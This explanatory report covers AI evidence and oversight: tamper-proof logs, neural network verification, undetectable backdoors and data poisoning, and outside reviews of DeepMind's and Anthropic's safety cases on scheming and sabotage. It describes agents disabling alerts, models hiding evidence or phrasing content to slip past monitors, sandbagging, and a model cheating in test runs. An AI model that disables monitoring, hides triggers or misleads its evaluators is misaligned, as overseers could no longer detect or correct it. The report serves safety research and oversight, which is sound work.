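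When an agent can switch off alerts, the absence of an alert may mean that nothing happened or that the agent switched them off. The agent's own account is not enough to establish which is true. In the worked example, the 95% coverage and the 80% detection rate would both depend on the agent's behaviour and would be lowest in the cases that matter most.

A developer can prevent an agent from altering its logs by keeping them on a separate system that the agent cannot access. That system can record each command as the agent sends it, and accept new entries while refusing changes to old ones. It can also check for a regular signal from the monitor and alert a person when the signal stops, so that nobody mistakes a monitor that has stopped working for one with nothing to report. A developer that relies on its logs should be able to show which permissions the agent had at the time, since a court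 may not accept an assurance that the agent would not have used them.

### Whether it pays to keep records

A log that helps a developer defend one case can be used as evidence against it in another. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that candour about risks is good for safety but "terrible for litigation", because frank memos and warnings help claimants show that a company foresaw the harm. They expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour. They add that a company would likely reply that it behaved responsibly by speaking openly about dangers and working to reduce them.

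*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly lower its liability and make insurance easier to get. This is evidence of what these professionals expect, but it doesn't show how AI cases end. It also concerns risk-management records, which a company writes knowing that outsiders may read them. Conversation logs are riskier for the company because they include whatever the model said.

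Whether a company benefits from deleting its logs depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose 100 people sue over separate conversations, and the chatbot did what 30 of them allege. A company with complete logs should lose 30 cases. Without logs, it may lose only ten, 20 fewer, if the claimants bear the burden and only ten of the 30 have screenshots. If the company bears the burden, it could lose all 100, which is 70 more than with logs.

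US law gives companies some room to avoid keeping logs. Under Rule 37(e), courts can penalize a company for losing evidence it had a duty to keep, but not for failing to create it. Routine early deletion is also usually safe until the company has reason to expect a lawsuit. In the EU, if a developer withholds logs it must disclose, the court presumes that its product was defective. A developer that lawfully deleted its logs before any claim would probably escape that presumption, because it has nothing to withhold. But the claimant could then argue that the missing logs make the defect excessively difficult to prove, and ask the court to presume it on that ground instead.

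## Mathematical proof and its limits

A mathematical proof can show that a model's output has a defined property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. Logs cover only past conversations, and tests cover only the prompts somebody tried. Engineers can prove such statements about small networks, and a few very narrow ones about large language models. To prove that a chatbot never encourages self-harm, a developer would first have to define "encourages self-harm" mathematically, and there is no agreed way to do that.

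### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, *a* and *b*, and computes

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative. The claim to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.

A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, first calculates the range of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose, so the verifier splits the inputs into two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the second neuron outputs zero and *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases show that *y* is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

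The best verifiers combine the same two steps, but a network with *n* such neurons may need up to 2^*n* cases. The standard small example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, so it could need up to 2^300 cases, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers can still check these networks because the ranges usually settle most neurons without splitting. One property they check is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

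Some of these proofs originally took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that this year's entrants had about two minutes for each. The competition also adopted a new format that can express statements about two runs of the same network. A lender with a small credit model could use this format to state that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision. A proof of that statement would be excellent evidence against a claim of direct discrimination but, like a paired test, would not answer a claim of indirect discrimination.

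### The largest models and properties so far

Much of the research concerns certified robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. One image classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of a set of small photos correctly. A verifier proved that the label stays correct for 66% of the photos under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. It ran out of time on about 7%. The proofs do not cover photos outside the set.

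One image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), though some of the tasks that use it change only a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers.

Two tasks relate to chatbots. In one, a separate language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier takes many rewordings of one question, treats the 30 numbers for each as a point, and draws the smallest box that contains all the points. It then tries to prove that the network recognises every point in the box as that question. The proof does not cover wordings that fall outside the box, and it does not show that the chatbot will answer honestly once the network has recognised the question.

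Ladner and Althoff (2026) acknowledge in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by considering one prompt at a time. Its program explores the model's possible replies, starting with the most likely, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. If 93% of the probability belongs to harmless replies, 2% to harmful ones and 5% to replies it has not explored, the failure rate for that prompt is certainly between 2% and 7%. This method can prove both a lower and an upper limit on a failure rate, whereas Nazeri and colleagues could prove only a lower limit.

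Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, spending about two minutes on each prompt and limiting replies to 32 tokens. On 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, they could prove at least a 90% chance of an acceptable reply for 142 prompts with the smallest model and for one prompt with the largest. Proving a failure rate below one in 100,000 would mean accounting for 99.999% of the probability, which is far harder, especially for long replies.

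| Model | Size | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 300 neurons | Properties of the advice across whole ranges of readings |
| Photo classifier | Seven layers | Correct labels under tiny colour changes, for 66% of test photos |
| GPT-2, an early language model | One layer at a time | A limit on an interpretability tool's error near a given sentence |
| Recent open language models | 4 to 70 billion parameters | Limits on the failure rate for one prompt and a short reply |

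A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. A court should therefore ask for a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

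### Defining what to prove

"Yes, I think that would help" is a kind reply to a teenager who is thinking of talking to a friend, but a dangerous one if he has just described a way to hurt himself. A list of forbidden words would miss the dangerous reply, so a definition of encouraging self-harm has to consider what the words mean in the whole conversation.

Researchers usually replace harmfulness with a test that a computer can decide. Wadhwa and colleagues count a reply as toxic if a particular classifier scores it at least 0.5. They note that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees are relative to the test they chose. The classifier can miss some harmful replies, just as a grader in a test run can, and a proof that relies on it would miss them too. In a product liability case, the parties would argue about whether the classifier's definition of toxicity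 matches the safety the public is entitled to expect.

The set of inputs is just as hard to define. A developer might want a proof to cover every way of saying the same thing, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that nobody has developed adequate mathematical models of changes in wording that preserve meaning. However, it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

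Some useful properties are easy to define because they concern the software around the model. A bank could try to prove that its software never passes the chatbot any customer's record other than the logged-in customer's. Such a proof would support the incapacity claim without any analysis of the neural network.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an ambitious use of proof in AI safety. It calls for three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, so the proposal does not require proof that harm is impossible.

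One objection is that nobody can prove that a world model is accurate. The world model for a collision-avoidance system would consist largely of the physics of flight, which engineers can test thoroughly, but one for a companion chatbot would have to predict how distressed teenagers react to what they read. If those predictions were poor, even a rigorous proof would provide little assurance.

The proposal allows for some uncertainty by having the world model overestimate the possible effects where feasible. But if the model counts self-harm by a vulnerable person as a possible effect of almost any sentence, no chatbot could pass verification. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that the world model does not have to be complete and that the detail it needs depends on the use. The approach therefore looks much more promising for controlling aircraft or power grids than for open-ended conversation.

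### What cheap proofs change

Proofs became much easier to produce in 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, some with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The AI solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). His *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why even obvious facts about computation take a lot of work to prove in Lean, then adds that OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the difficult theorems after he wrote the first draft.

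Writing the proof about a bank's customer records might once have been too expensive, but the bank could now ask an AI to write it. AI can also help to write verifiers. Vibecheck's developers describe the tool as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their instructions. It came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong answers.

But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. When OpenAI published a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement was correct, although it gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. Experts could make that comparison because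 they agreed on what the hypothesis meant, but they don't have the same agreement about what counts as encouraging self-harm.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the model

A proof can be much shorter if its author understands how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) demonstrated this with very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, the most direct proof requires running the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. Suppose researchers find that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. In a simplified version of the proof, they could make only about 2,000 comparisons to check that the larger of any two numbers gets more attention, and then check the copying.

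An explanation of how a model works never accounts for everything the model computes. A proof has to assume that the unexplained remainders all push towards the wrong answer, and these worst-case errors add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle. They suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof.

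The method has since become mainly a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful explanation of a model gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Working one layer at a time, Ladner and Althoff later proved limits on how far sparse autoencoders and similar tools can depart from the computation they describe. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when words were replaced with synonyms. Ladner and Althoff want to combine these proofs into one that covers a whole model, but the sets of inputs they can handle are still too small, by a factor of about five in one layer of GPT-2.

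### Proving fairness without revealing the model

The manufacturer in *Bridges* refused to reveal its training data. A zero-knowledge proof could satisfy both sides on some questions. It is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes how a company could use a zero-knowledge proof. The company first commits to a model and a dataset, which is like sealing them in an envelope so that it cannot change them. It then proves statistics about how the model treats different groups in that dataset. The regulator can confirm that the statistics are correct without seeing the model's parameters. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, report that earlier schemes handled only models with hundreds to thousands of parameters, and estimate that theirs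 is about 10,000 times faster.

Such a proof establishes the stated property only for the committed model on the committed data. If the company leaves rejected women out of the file, as in the earlier audit example, it can still give a valid proof of equal selection rates, so an auditor has to choose or check the data. The company also has to show that customers get the committed model, which it could do by proving that each decision came from that model.

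### Rice's theorem and hard problems

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving something about one particular program, although people often cite it to argue that proofs about AI are impossible. The theorem says that no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. A network with a limited input length and numbers of fixed precision also has only finitely many inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all, but doing so would take too much computation in practice.

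Rice's theorem matters more when the model writes programs. To prove that all code from its model is secure, a developer would need a way to decide whether any given program is secure, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that this is undecidable in general. The developer could instead restrict the model to a simple programming language, or reject any code that comes without a proof that it is secure.

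A more relevant worry is that checking a network can take impractically long. One of the competition's tasks turns logic formulas into networks, so that a verifier has to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis went further, implying that the time needed to verify some networks would grow exponentially with the number of inputs. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, so any argument that relies on it has lost its support. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the conclusions may still be true. The refutation will not speed up verifiers. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the formula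 has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

These results concern the hardest cases. A developer can make its own case easier by training its network so that a verifier can handle it, though the network usually loses some accuracy.

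### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Cryptography sets a stricter limit on the hidden-tendency claim. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a malicious developer can add a secret trigger, or backdoor, to any classifier. The altered model checks its input for a hidden digital signature and misbehaves only if the signature is valid. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature in any realistic time, so an auditor who can only send inputs will not find one that triggers the misbehavior.

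An auditor who can read the model's files might notice the code that checks signatures. A second construction hides the trigger even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker secretly chooses those numbers so that they contain a trigger but look random. For one type of model, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers believe it is, because it is related to problems that some modern encryption relies on. Language models train all their layers, so this result does not directly apply to them.

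Where such a result applies, any efficient check that passes 99% of honest models must also pass about 99% of models with the trigger. Passing the check would then leave the probability of a trigger about the same.

An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who add labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for when to misbehave. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no trigger that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a bank would not have until somebody had used it.

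The rogue engineer in the bank example could therefore hide a trigger much more securely by changing the weights or the random numbers than by adding a phrase to the training data. To guard against this, a developer could let an auditor supply the random numbers, rerun the training and compare the resulting weights. This is practical for a small credit model, but for a leading language model the rerun would cost about as much as the original training, and rounding differences between computers could produce different weights even if nobody had tampered with either run.

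## Complete safety cases under outside review

A proof, a test run or a scan of a model's internals can support only part of a claim that the model is safe. To support the whole claim, a developer has to combine such evidence into one argument, which outsiders can then search for its weakest step. Few AI developers have published an argument detailed enough for outsiders to do this. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for a Gemini model, and Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its Claude models will commit sabotage. Reviewers found substantial gaps in both companies' arguments, although Anthropic's reviewers still agreed with its main conclusion.

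### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when employees used it inside the company. They argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. They did not try to show that the model had good goals.

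Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know what kind of system it is and how people are using it, and to act on that knowledge. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled.

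The team wrote five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something it was not supposed to do and then hide the evidence. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. It also did not reliably pass the situational awareness tests. Most of these gave it a task it could finish only by noticing a restriction and changing a configuration file. A test of sabotaging decisions was less reassuring, because current models swayed people 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

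### What the reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report how six of them examined this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Then they modelled the system, worked out routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and built counter-arguments. They tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

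The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating a clear claim, publishing its tests and listing many of the argument's possible defeaters itself. But they could not tell exactly what the claim covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from one incident. DeepMind also had not explained whether "internal deployment" covered only its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

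Their most important objection is that severe harm may not require top-level stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, though this loss is a poor counterexample because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Nobody had to outwit an overseer in either case. A scheming model would still have to make its sabotage look like an honest mistake, which takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed.

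Deployment could also give the model an ability it lacks on its own. An agent may learn about its situation from its instructions, its memory or an employee who gives it a password. DeepMind mainly tested the model without the tools, memory and permissions it would have when deployed.

The tests were also less varied than their number suggests. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests used the same configuration-file trick, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. DeepMind had offered no evidence that the model was not sandbagging, although it had acknowledged that sandbagging could undermine its argument. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not do these particular tasks,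 but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

The reviewers recommended that developers state which decision a safety case supports, describe the whole system and its oversight, and provide their own analysis of how harm could happen. Developers should also explain what would make the case expire. DeepMind's case needed this explanation because it relied on the model lacking some abilities, such as planning, that DeepMind was working to improve. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of their criticisms would be less serious if the document was only a research exercise.

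### How doubts add up

An argument that needs every one of its claims to be true is weaker than any single claim in it. If five independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

To be 95% confident in the whole argument, a developer would need about 99% confidence in each of its five claims. With 95% confidence in each claim, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95% if the claims are not independent. It is 75% when no two are ever false together, and 95% when they are always all true or all false.

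Adding alternatives to the argument has the opposite effect, and the reviewers recommended doing so. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that Gemini lacks one of them, and the chance of Gemini lacking at least one is 96% if the two judgements are independent. But if a model could cause severe harm with either ability, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both, and the chance of Gemini lacking both is 64%.

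The 96% also depends on the two sets of tests not both being wrong for the same reason. A model that deliberately failed both sets would presumably have both situational awareness and stealth. If the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that Gemini did this, the chance that it lacks at least one of these abilities is at most 90%.

A model may do no harm even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so doubt about the argument is different from the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 if the five-claim argument fails. The 23% chance that it fails then contributes a risk of about one in 4,400, which is more than 2,000 times the limit of one in ten million per year in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. A developer that claims a risk below that limit therefore has to be almost certain of its reasoning.

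Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these because they thought that the probabilities would be too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped too much. They also did not rate their confidence in the whole case, because too many defeaters were still unanswered.

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the danger that a model, acting on its own, will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a weakness in safety code that a later model could exploit. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which they judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also explained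 why each of nine routes to a catastrophe was unlikely.

The evaluation nonprofit METR saw the unredacted report and asked for further evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might be able to deceive without writing down its reasoning. Training could have made simple forms of deception almost instinctive, and then neither the model's written reasoning nor the tests would necessarily reveal them.

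The review also led Anthropic to correct a claim that an outsider could not have checked. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning that could make the reasoning less revealing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR could not verify everything it heard, however. It had planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing several employees but had completed only one interview when it published.

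### Opus 4.6 and the limits of the evidence

By February 2026 Anthropic had a more capable model to defend, Claude Opus 4.6, and its argument relied more on the model's tendencies. The new report made four general claims:

- Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
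- The model's limited ability to reason privately and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. It thought the model might recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and the previous model in five, although METR had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

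METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first called this likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, so in the final results none of the 16 thought the model could do it. METR did not know how much pressure the five had felt. Even without pressure, 16 opinions set only a loose limit. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again criticised the use of a staff survey, and found that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

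METR could doubt one of the four claims and still accept the conclusion because the claims partly back each other up. Even if the model could hide dangerous goals, it might lack the skill to carry out a long plan without anyone noticing. METR agreed with the claim that the model lacks this skill, although it thought the evidence for it had significant gaps.

METR also said that it would have been less confident in its agreement if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model. Weeks without an incident are also weak evidence about rare disasters, as Feynman warned after Challenger. Public use also differs from the internal work that gives a model its best chance of sabotage.

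### How the conclusion changed

In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant danger for this model, but said the same standard would not be enough for more capable ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before first using it internally, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only later. A writer for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, questioned how reliably Anthropic's assessment would have caught a misaligned model.

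Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report raised the estimate to "low". The risk report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily inside the company but did not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident than before about Model 2's abilities because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

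| Date | Main models | Anthropic's estimate of the risk | Outside response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | METR agreed, with three significant objections |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | METR agreed, but was unsure whether the model could hide its goals |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Redwood Research questioned the assessment |
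| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | The trust had not requested a review |

The direction of the change is clear but its size is not, because "very low" and "low" have no stated probabilities. METR had already complained that Anthropic never said how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, a regulator cannot tell whether a new result should change the conclusion.

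### Internal use and human understanding

Employees can use a model for weeks or months before its release, with more permissions than a customer would get. A safety case written for the release comes too late to cover that period, and a model like Model 2 may never need one. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice, already require some reporting on internal use but let the developer decide much of what to include.

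Delaney and colleagues would organise the report around means, motive and opportunity. For a model that misbehaves on its own, capability tests would show its means, and honeypots (staged chances to misbehave) and records of past misbehaviour would give evidence about its motive. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and how closely people monitor it. The report would cover the same three factors for dishonest employees, but only the regulator would see that part, since it could help someone plan a theft.

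If harm requires all three, a developer needs to rule out only one. Opportunity is usually the easiest to check, because an engineer can inspect a list of the model's permissions but has no such list of its motives. A model without access to the code that trains its successor cannot sabotage that code directly. But companies have a strong commercial reason to grant that access, because they want their models to work on the code.

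A good report also has little effect if the people who approve a model do not understand it, as with the Nimrod safety case. AI can now write a document that looks coherent even if no human has understood its argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and other colleagues, proposes that the person making the decision sign a statement of what they do and do not understand. Others could then test whether that person can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it. For example, an executive might have to name a test result that would make them withdraw approval.

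The team tried the method on a fictional robot company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and found that it changed the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. But they have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers, and an executive who understands an argument well could still approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

### How independent the reviewers are

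METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto the review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said the missing information did not affect its major conclusions. A veto is worrying because a company could publish only the favourable reviews, but Anthropic let METR tell people that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared.

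Reviewers gained more access late in 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

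These arrangements address the problem that METR had in 2025, when it depended heavily on the company's own answers. But these reviewers are there because the companies agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. The power to delay a release also matters, because a critical review that appears a month after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

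### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

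OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The account omits how many employees share these doubts and which test results prompted them, so outsiders cannot weigh it as they could a published safety case. But these employees may have seen evidence that no outside reviewer has. If a developer told a regulator that such a model was safe, the regulator would have good reason to ask for the internal test results and to interview staff without their managers present.
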